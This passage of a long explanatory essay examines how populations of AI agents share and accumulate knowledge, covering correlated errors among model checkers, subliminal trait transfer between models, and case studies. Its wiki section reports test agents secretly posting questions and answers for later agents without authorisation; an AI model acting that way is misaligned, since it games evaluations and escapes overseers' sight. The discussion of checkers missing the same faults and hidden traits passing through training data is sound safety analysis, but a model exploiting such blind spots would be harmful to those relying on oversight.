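| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

Every partly connected group that found both ingredients went on to combine them. The fully connected groups had better remedies early on, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 turns. Players usually adopted a new ingredient within two turns of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path. By then, they would have lost points by going back to the start of the other path.

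Separating people into pairs didn't guarantee that the pairs would try different things. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine. Identical AI copies seem especially prone to this, because separating them into teams doesn't give them different first ideas.

Derex and Boyd designed the game to reward combining two paths, and copying in it is effortless. They expect small, isolated groups in real life to lose more skills and innovate more slowly, so some intermediate level of contact should work best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) reached the same conclusion. AI teams can save everything they learn, so isolation should harm them less than it harms people. The main harms to AI teams should be duplicated work and delay.

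### When fast sharing is better

If a problem has only one peak, every series of improvements leads to it, and sharing gets everyone there sooner. Fast sharing is also better when time is short, because groups that share quickly are ahead early on.

Well-connected groups also do better on some problems with many peaks. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, they were better at searching a rugged two-dimensional map. Derex and Boyd attribute this to the players' ability to jump to any point on the map, so a group stuck on a low peak could still find a higher one in a single move. Players in Derex and Boyd's remedy game had to work through each path in order. Most technology is more like the remedy game, since many inventions become possible only after earlier ones.

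The effect of sharing also depends on what people share. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, had people solve complex problems in networks of 16. Dense clusters of contacts led them to gather more diverse information but propose less diverse theories. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a model in which agents can copy solutions or work them out together. Sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense networks did better when agents mostly collaborated. Groups in dense networks could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

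These findings suggest that operators of AI teams could share data and test results immediately but hold back proposed solutions for a while, much as the MATLAB organisers hid entries for the first two days of their later contests. None of these studies tested this policy on AI teams.

### How similar are the answers of language models?

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

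Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers that formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Answers to the same request share a subject, so they would score higher for similarity than random pairs even if all were original. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs aren't a fair baseline. Answers from 50 people to the same request would be a better one. The models tested include older ones such as GPT-4o, and a model's use of a stock metaphor isn't strong evidence about how it would approach a research problem. Still, the results show that running a model 50 times can produce far fewer than 50 different ideas.

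### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Agents that start with different views may still converge if they copy the majority. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a test of this by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*. Each agent began with one of two arbitrary options. One agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. Most of the ten models tested tended to pick the more popular option, even though the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

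The same mathematics describes how atoms in a magnet come to point the same way. In a standard form of that model, the probability of choosing option A is:

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2β*m*))

Here *m* is A's share of the choices minus B's share, and β is the "majority force", which differs between language models. If 60% of agents currently prefer A, then *m* = 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent picks A about 60% of the time, so the split stays roughly the same. With β = 3, the next agent picks A 77% of the time. Once the split reaches 77 to 23, the chance of picking A rises to 96%, and the group is soon close to unanimous.

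Large groups of agents can split before they agree. The estimated maximum group size for agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, so using them may not increase variety.

This experiment is weak evidence about real work, because neither option was right and following the majority had no downside. An agent that follows the majority on a meaningless choice may still resist it when it has evidence that the majority is wrong. De Marzo says the result shows a basic ingredient of coordination, and warns that conformity alone could lead a group of well-behaved agents into bad collective behaviour.

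### When all the checkers miss the same fault

Shared habits matter most when one instance checks another's work. Suppose each of five checkers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a particular fault is:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032 = 0.032%

If the checkers are identical and read the work in the same way, they may all miss an error whenever one of them does. The chance that they all miss it is then 20%, which is 625 times as high as if they missed errors independently.

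Real checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated samples from one model, and 0.42 between the errors of six different models of similar accuracy. If those correlations also applied to checking, two samples of one model would both miss 16.8% of faults and two different models would both miss 10.7%, compared with 4% for independent checkers.

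The correlation between pairs of checkers can be misleading for larger panels. Suppose every checker misses the same 5% of faults, and each independently misses enough of the others to bring its total to 20%. The correlation between any two checkers is then only 0.21, but a panel of five, or even a thousand, will still miss at least 5% of faults.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, and all of them got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong. Multiple-choice tests can hide such shared failures because some models will guess correctly. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested on them. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models got the same ten wrong.

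Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the number of effective votes was:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

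On the same task, Kohli found 5.8 effective votes for human judges. The comparison with the models probably favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If the models shared a defensible reading that most people rejected, it counted as a shared error.

The same pattern appears in a field with more settled answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

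*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors. Better models can still share fewer errors overall, because they make fewer errors. In the formula, two checkers that each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.6, miss the same 6.4% of faults, compared with 10.7% for the less accurate pair with a correlation of 0.42.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

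A model can also pass on a trait through material that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained a student from the same base model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls. The student often came to name owls as its favourite animal and to mention them in answers to everyday questions.

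A short calculation shows why the shared starting model matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has then changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a prompt *x*, their outputs differ by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) records how strongly each weight affects the output. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by:

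δ = η Σ *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ

Here η is the size of the step. Comparing the direction of this step with the teacher's change gives:

Δ · δ = η Σ |*J*(*x*)Δ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. As the student learns to match the teacher's numbers, it may also pick up some of the changes that made the teacher love owls. If the student started from different weights, *J*(*x*) would differ between the two models and the result wouldn't hold. The calculation doesn't show how strong the effect will be.

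In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from an instruction, not a change in its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal state. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Each model represents ideas in its own way, so a vector that affects one model's numbers may not help another model predict them. Vectors for the same traits in a different model, OLMo, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

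Later experiments gave conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended heavily on the opening instructions, which told the student what it was called. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same opening instructions used in its training, and in 0.9% when tested with different ones.

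Feng and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't require LoRA. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA addition. With 500,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set of examples many times did not have the same effect as adding more examples. They also found weak transfer between different base models.

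Reading the training data doesn't reliably reveal the problem. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested students trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often pick up related traits too, so testing only for the teacher's own trait may miss part of the change.

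An AI company that trains its next model on the work of its current instances creates some of the same conditions, because the models share an ancestor and there are plenty of new examples. The shared weights that let instances exchange caches without loss also make hidden traits easier to pass on. But in these experiments, all the training examples came from a teacher with the trait. If one instance in a million picked up a bad habit, it would supply only about a millionth of the data. The risk is greater if the habit is common to a whole line of models, or if the company trains heavily on the output of one specialist. Most studies cover simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues say it is still unknown which complex behaviours can pass on this way.

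### What restores variety?

Operators can run identical copies in different ways by changing the prompts, making the choice of words more random, or giving instances different data or roles. They can also use several models. The evidence for these remedies varies a lot.

More randomness helps a little. When Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method designed to increase variety, the share of similarity scores above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%. Rewording the prompt may not help much either. Kohli's panel provided between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes across three prompts, two levels of randomness and several tasks. This result doesn't show what would happen if each judge had a different role or saw different evidence. Giving instances different data seems more promising, because a checker that has run the program can notice faults that rereading the code would not reveal.

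Mixing models can improve accuracy when the models are about equally good. In Chen's tests on difficult multiple-choice questions, three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples of the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. But when Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member, because the weaker models often outvoted it.

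Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from choosing checkers from different families. Doing so lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker's accuracy often matters more than its independence.

The POLIS experiment also mixed models from different developers, and they learned more together than alone. That result doesn't separate the benefit of different models from the benefit of having any peers to check the work.

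Variety helps much more when an external check can identify the right answer. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but voting failed to select many of those correct answers. On Chen's competition mathematics problems, at least one model was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. A proof kernel or a good set of tests could find a single correct attempt among many wrong ones. Without such a check, the right answer may be produced by a mixed population but not selected.

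An operator can also detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Two models that accept both claims share an error. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept only the false claim.

### Correcting every copy at once

One clear advantage of uniformity is that a single correction works everywhere. If a million instances run the same weights, an operator can fix a fault once, test the new version and send it to all of them. With 50 different models, the operator might need to make and test 50 separate fixes.

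A widespread fault may also be discovered sooner. If a fault causes one failure in every 10,000 tasks, one instance doing ten tasks a day would fail about once every three years, but a million such instances would fail 1,000 times a day. People will soon report obvious failures, such as crashes, but a thousand wrong answers a day can go unnoticed if they look right, and asking more copies to check them may only produce more copies that agree.

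Until the fault is corrected, every instance has it, so none can safely take over the work. An operator could keep a second, independently developed model for important checks and emergencies. This would cost more, and the two models might still share some faults, but if only one model had a fault, the operator could keep using the other.

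## Have populations of AI agents accumulated knowledge in practice?

A population of agents accumulates knowledge if later agents build on what earlier ones found and, because of that, do better than isolated agents with the same total resources. Having a shared library doesn't show this, since the agents may never open it, and neither does beating a single agent, since a thousand agents without a library will often do that just by making more attempts.

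Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, wrote a version of this test as an inequality. If there are *G* generations and each learns for a time *T*, then accumulation requires:

score of generation *G* after time *T* > score of one agent after time *G* × *T*

Five generations that practise for an hour each therefore have to beat one agent that practises for five hours. For a team working in parallel, the fair comparison is with the same model working separately and using the same number of tokens.

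### Newcomers who watch their predecessors

Cook and colleagues' agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, not language models. They had three tasks. In the first, they predicted a fixed sequence of digits, gaining a point for each right guess and losing one for each wrong one. In the second, they moved around a grid, seeing only the nearby squares, and had to find the order in which to visit a series of goals. The third was the travelling salesperson problem, in which they had to find a short route through a set of cities with some or all of their positions hidden.

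Each newcomer could sometimes see the best agent of the previous generation doing the same task. The chance of seeing it at any moment fell steadily from one trial to the next. With *K* trials, numbered from 0, it was:

*p* = 1 − *k* / (*K* − 1)

With five trials, this gives 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. In the last trial the newcomer had to manage alone. The best newcomer then became the model for the next generation.

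In one version, the weights stayed fixed and each agent kept what it learned in a temporary internal memory, much as a language model uses its context. Successive generations improved, and they overtook single agents on the digit and grid tasks. On the travelling salesperson task, they beat an agent trained for episodes one generation long. Agents trained for the longer episodes hardly learned anything, so this result is weak evidence of how generations and single agents would compare with equal resources.

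In the other version, each generation started from random weights and trained alongside its predecessor. On the digit task, the new agents outperformed a single agent trained for five times as long as one generation after just one handover. Successive generations also outperformed the longer single run on the grid task. On the travelling salesperson task, they outperformed it after two generations but improved little after that.

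Copying an agent's weights exactly and continuing to train is, in effect, training one agent for longer. The generations outperformed such an agent, even though newcomers could only watch their predecessors and so inherited less than an exact copy would have. Cook and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a break tends to settle early on habits from its first experiences. Resetting the last two layers of a single agent's network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best, so part of the benefit came from starting afresh.

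Newcomers also needed an incentive to explore. Cook and colleagues first trained the agents in the fixed-weights version beside an expert that made deliberate mistakes. Agents came to depend on the expert and accumulated less on the digit task if it was too accurate, but didn't learn to use what they saw if it was too erratic.

These results meet the test on small problems with automatic scores. However, the inequality counts one learner per generation, while each generation had several members and the researchers picked the best to pass on its behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from that selection.

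### Language models trained on their group's work

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, set a stricter standard for groups of language models. They count the tokens a group uses and work out how many independent agents the same tokens would pay for. If each independent agent has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of *n* agents does so is:

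1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 6, this is 74%. No method of choosing among the six answers, whether a vote or a perfect judge, can do better. If a group beats that figure, its members must have produced right answers by exchanging something.

Groups can beat independent agents that use the same number of tokens when each member holds different information. In the HiddenBench benchmark, four agents each know some private facts, and the facts they all know point to a wrong answer. Agents with 27 billion weights that simply forwarded their private facts got 95.9% right, 31 points more than independent agents using the same number of tokens. Agents that posted messages freely on a common board got 36.9%. They tended to post conclusions drawn from partial facts, and readers adopted those conclusions. This supports sharing facts before proposing solutions, at least when no agent has all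 the facts.

Communication didn't help when every agent in a group saw the same question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, groups that used a common board or debated did not reliably beat a single agent.

To test whether groups could improve over generations, He and colleagues built a larger set of problems whose facts were split among agents. They kept the messages that passed an automatic check, mainly opening messages that covered all the writer's private facts, and trained the next generation on them without an answer key. The table shows how far a group of four agents, each with 9 billion weights, scored above or below independent agents of the original model using the same number of tokens. The group had not trained on the test problems.

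| Group | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original model | −25.3 |
| First trained generation | −2.8 |
| Second generation, trained on the first generation's messages | +15.9 |
| Control, trained the same way on the original model's messages | −3.3 |

To separate the effect of inheritance from that of extra training, the control model followed the same recipe as the second generation but learned from the original model instead of the first generation. It ended 19 points lower. In four repetitions, the second generation beat the control every time, by an average of 11.5 points.

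The generations mostly inherited a way of working. Part of the second generation's gain came from shorter messages, because He and colleagues kept the shortest of four acceptable versions. In a related experiment with a longer debate, agents performed no better alone after training, but their groups improved.

A longer series used PlanBench, where agents plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. A simulator checked each plan, and every generation trained on its predecessor's successful plans.

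| Generation | Group's plan works | One agent's final plan works | Model calls cut off at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.3% | 42.3% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 61.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 70.7% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 75.2% | 29.7% |

A fourth generation reached 95.0%. The third column suggests that individual agents improved along with the group. But the original model ran out of tokens in most of its calls, so some of the rise may come from learning to think more briefly. On fresh problems, the gain over the previous generation shrank quickly, from 29.5 points to 8.0 and then 2.4.

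The equal-token comparison counts the tokens a group uses on a test, but not the resources used to train it. One HiddenBench experiment accounted for training more fairly by also training agents on their own solo work, with the same limits on tasks and training tokens. The agents trained on group work did better. In POLIS, four models also ended ahead of the best method for learning alone. Both results depended on a reliable check of what went into training.

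### Inventions that outlast their makers

Agents can also inherit tools without any change to their weights. SwarmWorld, a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, puts hundreds of initially identical language-model agents in a shared world with raw materials, where they design devices and write the programs that control them. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the simulator then removes the agents and tests whether the devices cope with disturbances the agents never saw. Whether a device works therefore depends on the simulator rather than on the agents' agreement.

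Devices stayed in the world for later agents to find. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes them as blueprints for later agents to copy and refine. An agent that found a control program could also run it without rewriting it. According to Envisioning, most reuse began when an agent came across a device rather than heard about one from another agent. Some of Zwirner and Thornton's volunteers similarly learned from finished baskets, but the devices' working parts included code that an agent could copy exactly.

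SwarmWorld also compared connected societies of agents with isolated agents. The connected societies built broader and more resilient collections of devices than the best of the isolated searches, but the isolated searches remained competitive at producing the single best device. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers as calling this a "bounded form of swarm advantage".

Breadth may favour a group even without inheritance, depending on how one counts. Suppose there are ten kinds of useful device, and each of 20 isolated agents has a 10% chance of inventing any given kind. The best agent will typically have three kinds. Put all 20 agents' inventions together, though, and they will cover about nine:

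10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 8.8

A society would thus show a large advantage over the best isolated agent just from adding up its members' inventions, even if no agent improved on another's. The resilience of SwarmWorld's devices is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that agents maintained or improved what others had built. SwarmWorld therefore meets the test for a working collection of technology, with some doubt about how much of the gain is accumulation. It doesn't clearly meet the test for the best single invention.

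Other simulations provide evidence of inheritance but not of better performance. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents left texts that later agents could read and revise, and some used markers left by others to navigate and gather food. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), groups of three agents had no memory between turns but shared a text store that gradually decayed. They found ways to maintain the store and kept developing its stories and records, but stories can survive and change without helping anyone do a task better.

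### Answers left on a German wiki

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a small German wiki. The agents were not authorised to do this. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment.

Each agent had to look up a number on a public statistics website, then answer variations of the same question, five or six questions in all. The test usually paused for ten to ninety minutes after each answer. When the test ended, the agent lost everything it had learned. Agents that had reached the fourth question wrote down the questions and the answers they had given, so that agents still on the second could prepare.

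De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the surviving record of 14,591 edits to 4,579 pages. They concentrated on 1,201 usernames that had written at least once on a page about a test task. The record includes the full text of each page after every edit, so they could compare what an agent wrote with what it could have seen beforehand. They built a simple model of each of three choices:

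- **Where to write.** In the model, an agent creates a new page 26% of the time, the rate in the data. Otherwise it picks a line at random from the last 100 in the wiki's list of recent edits and writes on that page.
- **What to call itself.** Agents built usernames from pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". In the model, an agent copies each of three pieces from the last 30 usernames 93% of the time and invents a new piece 7% of the time.
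- **How to word a message.** For example, some agents called the fourth question "R4" and others called it "#4". In the model, an agent mostly copies the forms on the page, in proportion to how common they are there, with a small chance of using its own preferred form regardless.

The wording model has a short formula. If ρ is the share of form A among the examples in view, the chance that the next agent writes A is:

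*P*(A) = μ(A) + [1 − μ(A) − μ(B)] × ρ

Here μ(A) is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and μ(B) is the chance of writing B when the page shows only A. Agents that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" about 5% of the time. If agents that see only "R4" write "#4" 4% of the time, and four-fifths of the examples on a page say "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78%.

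The models fitted well. The username model produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the data. The page model closely matched how many agents gathered on each page:

| Usernames writing on the same page | Share of pages in the model | Share of pages in the data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

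A page's visibility in the recent list predicted whether an agent would choose it much better than its number of past writers did. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, a page with ten lines in the list was about eight times as likely to attract the next agent as a page with one line. Among similarly visible pages, having a few past writers roughly doubled the chance, but having more made no further difference. Some pages still became very popular because each new edit put a page back at the top of the list.

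None of the models has a term for quality. This fits the laboratory experiments in which agents followed majorities on a meaningless choice, and it means whoever writes first can set a convention for everyone who arrives later. However, "R4" is no better or worse than "#4", so the models' good fit doesn't show that agents would copy a wrong answer as readily as a right one. De Marzo and colleagues also had no log of what agents read, only of what was available to them.

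The agents never built an index. At the end, the wiki had 3,769 live pages and 1,022 links between them, and 88% of the pages had no incoming link. An agent could find a page only through the list of recent edits or by guessing its name. Almost all of the 5,929 edits by these agents fell in one week, an average of about 850 a day. At that rate, a page that nobody edited again would drop out of the last 100 lines of the list within about three hours, or sooner if other visitors were also editing. The typical page that a moderator removed had stayed online for about 15 days, and for most of that time its text was intact but a newcomer had little chance of finding it.

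The wiki gave short-lived agents a memory that outlasted them, and later agents clearly used at least its conventions. Whether this improved their performance is unknown, because the study covers what agents wrote, not how they scored, and had no comparison group without the wiki. Even a large rise in scores would be weak evidence of accumulated knowledge, because scores can rise without anyone learning more about the subject, as when students use a leaked answer sheet that becomes useless once the questions change.

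### A store that only one agent can see

Abrahamsson and colleagues ran a small experiment that included the comparison missing from the wiki. They gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store intermediate results, without mentioning that other agents existed. One agent had to add up the digits of 861298, and another the digits of 659838. Both then had to report the product of the two sums, but neither knew the other's number. The sums are 34 and 39, so the answer is 1,326.

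When all four agents shared one store, both members of the pair got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently, and both got it right in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store that looked exactly the same, they succeeded in none. Nothing else changed, so sharing caused the success.

Whether agents used the store depended on one sentence in their instructions telling them to check their workspace again before submitting. GPT-6 Astra's agents read another agent's entry in all 50 runs with that sentence and in 1 of 50 without it. When the sentence was missing, they looked at the store once at the start, found it empty and did not look again.

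Agents also did not accept every saved result they read. In one run, two agents working on different problems saved their results under the same name, so one of them read back the other's 77 instead of its own 52. It noted that the saved value was wrong and submitted 52. This agent could check the value itself, whereas the agents multiplying sums had to trust their partner's figure.

The experiment shows that knowledge passed between agents, but not that it accumulated. The researchers designed the main problem so that isolated agents couldn't solve it, and the exchange ended after one step.

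### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is a much more impressive case. The equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. As OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains, its agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The project began on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. It proceeded roughly as follows:

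1. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. Agents could exchange messages only within their own group.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). They proved that such a flow can break down even with no outside force.
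3. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
4. Groups tried different approaches. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed them on in new prompts.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such guidance found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing it in Lean and checking it.

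This arrangement resembles Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups, which explored separately before combining their findings. It also dealt with the volume of messages. The agents sent 2.7 million while solving Navier–Stokes, far more than would fit in any one agent's context window.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in all, or 48,000 for every message sent. Even if messages averaged 1,000 tokens, communication would have made up only about 2% of their output. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, each produced about 41 tokens per second. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed about 100 years to produce the same amount of text.

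The agents also relied heavily on earlier work by people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the outside force in their solution wasn't smooth enough to settle the prize problem. The remaining task was to build a similar sequence with a smooth force.

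Credit is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and Scientific American reports that he alleges OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

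### What one success can't show

By OpenAI's account, the Navier–Stokes project meets the first half of the test. The successful group's prompts included earlier agents' results, and the Lean check leaves no reasonable doubt that the proof is correct. But OpenAI hasn't described a run in which agents with the same resources worked without sharing, and Carlini hasn't described one for the C compiler project either.

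Without such a run, the proof could owe much or little to sharing. Suppose each agent, working alone, had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents would succeed is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%

Lean would have identified the successful attempt among the failures, and the result would have looked the same from outside. The project fitted 100 years of writing into 88 hours by running many agents at once, which isolated agents could also have done. But if a lone agent had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, 10,000 isolated agents would almost certainly all have failed, and sharing would explain most of the success. The project's figures aren't enough to tell which case applies.

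During the work, OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of its model and moved more agents to the problem. Its researchers decided that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target. Any of these changes could explain the agents' success. The Euler result might have helped mainly by showing people where to focus, rather than by supplying steps in the proof.

A proper comparison would hold the model and the number of tokens fixed, and vary what the agents receive. Some groups would get both the Euler solution and the collected insights, some only one, and some neither. Each arrangement would need several runs, since one success or failure could be luck.

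That would be expensive for a problem this hard. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the solution cost "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, so running each of the four arrangements five times would cost about $130 million.

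The Euler problem would be far cheaper to repeat. If its 100 agents wrote at the same speed as the others, they produced about 740 million tokens in 50 hours, which would cost about $37,000 at the same prices. Twenty runs with messages and 20 without would cost about $1.5 million. The model would have to be one that hadn't been trained on the published solution and couldn't look it up online. The experiment would test whether exchanging messages helped the agents solve Euler, but not whether the Euler result helped them solve Navier–Stokes.

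## How much faster does improvement become?

Suppose a research group works in a cycle. It finds something new, passes it on to everyone who needs it, checks it, and integrates it with what the group already has. If passing on takes a share *s* of the cycle and then becomes instant and free, the other three stages still take as long as before, so the cycle speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s*)

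This comes to 1.4 times for *s* = 0.3 and 10 times for *s* = 0.9. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only one part.

Exact copying therefore brings a tenfold speed-up only if people spend nine-tenths of their time passing knowledge on. The actual share depends on what counts as passing knowledge on. If training counts, a scientist who studies until 30 and retires at 65 spends 46% of those 65 years on it. Scientists who started fully trained would each have 65 working years instead of 35, or 1.9 times as many. Among people who have already trained, the share is probably smaller. Epoch AI has divided the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. If there were exactly sixty, all equally long, and six consisted only of passing on knowledge, cutting the time for those six to zero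 would speed up the work by only 11%.

When other stages get faster, copying takes up a larger share of the cycle, so speeding it up helps more. In a ten-day cycle, finding an improvement might take four days, copying it three, checking it two and integrating it one. Instant copying would cut the cycle to seven days, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If AI had already made finding ten times faster, the cycle would take 6.4 days, and instant copying would cut it to 3.4, a speed-up of 1.9 times.

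### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats finding as a fixed amount of work that copying doesn't affect. In fact, copying also gives an operator as many searchers as the hardware can run. If each searcher has a probability *p* of finding the answer on any given day, and *n* of them search independently, the average wait in days is:

1 / [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With *p* = 0.01, one searcher needs 100 days on average, ten need 10.5 and a hundred need 1.6. A thousand need almost exactly one day, the length of a single attempt, so adding more can't shorten the search. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. With that many agents, the length of one attempt may matter more than the supply of searchers. Identical copies would do worse than the formula predicts because they tend to try the same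 things.

A group can also overlap the stages by working on several discoveries at once, each at a different stage. Its output then depends on the slowest stage. In the ten-day cycle, finding is the slowest stage, so the group completes one discovery every four days whether or not copying is instant. With instant copying, each discovery arrives three days sooner, but the group doesn't make any more of them. But if each discovery depends on the one before, the group must finish the whole cycle before it starts the next search, and the original formula applies.

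The biggest omission is that one discovery can make the next easier or harder to find. Suppose a group completes ten cycles a year and each makes its tools 2% better. After ten years, the tools are 7.2 times as good. If free copying lets the group complete 1.43 times as many cycles, the tools are 17 times as good. Suppose instead that the easiest discoveries come first and each takes 2% longer than the last. In ten years, the group makes 55 discoveries without free copying and 68 with it, only 24% more. The same gain in speed can therefore have a large or small effect, depending on how each discovery affects the next, and this can't be calculated from the gains from copying alone.

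### Mathematics, software and physical experiments

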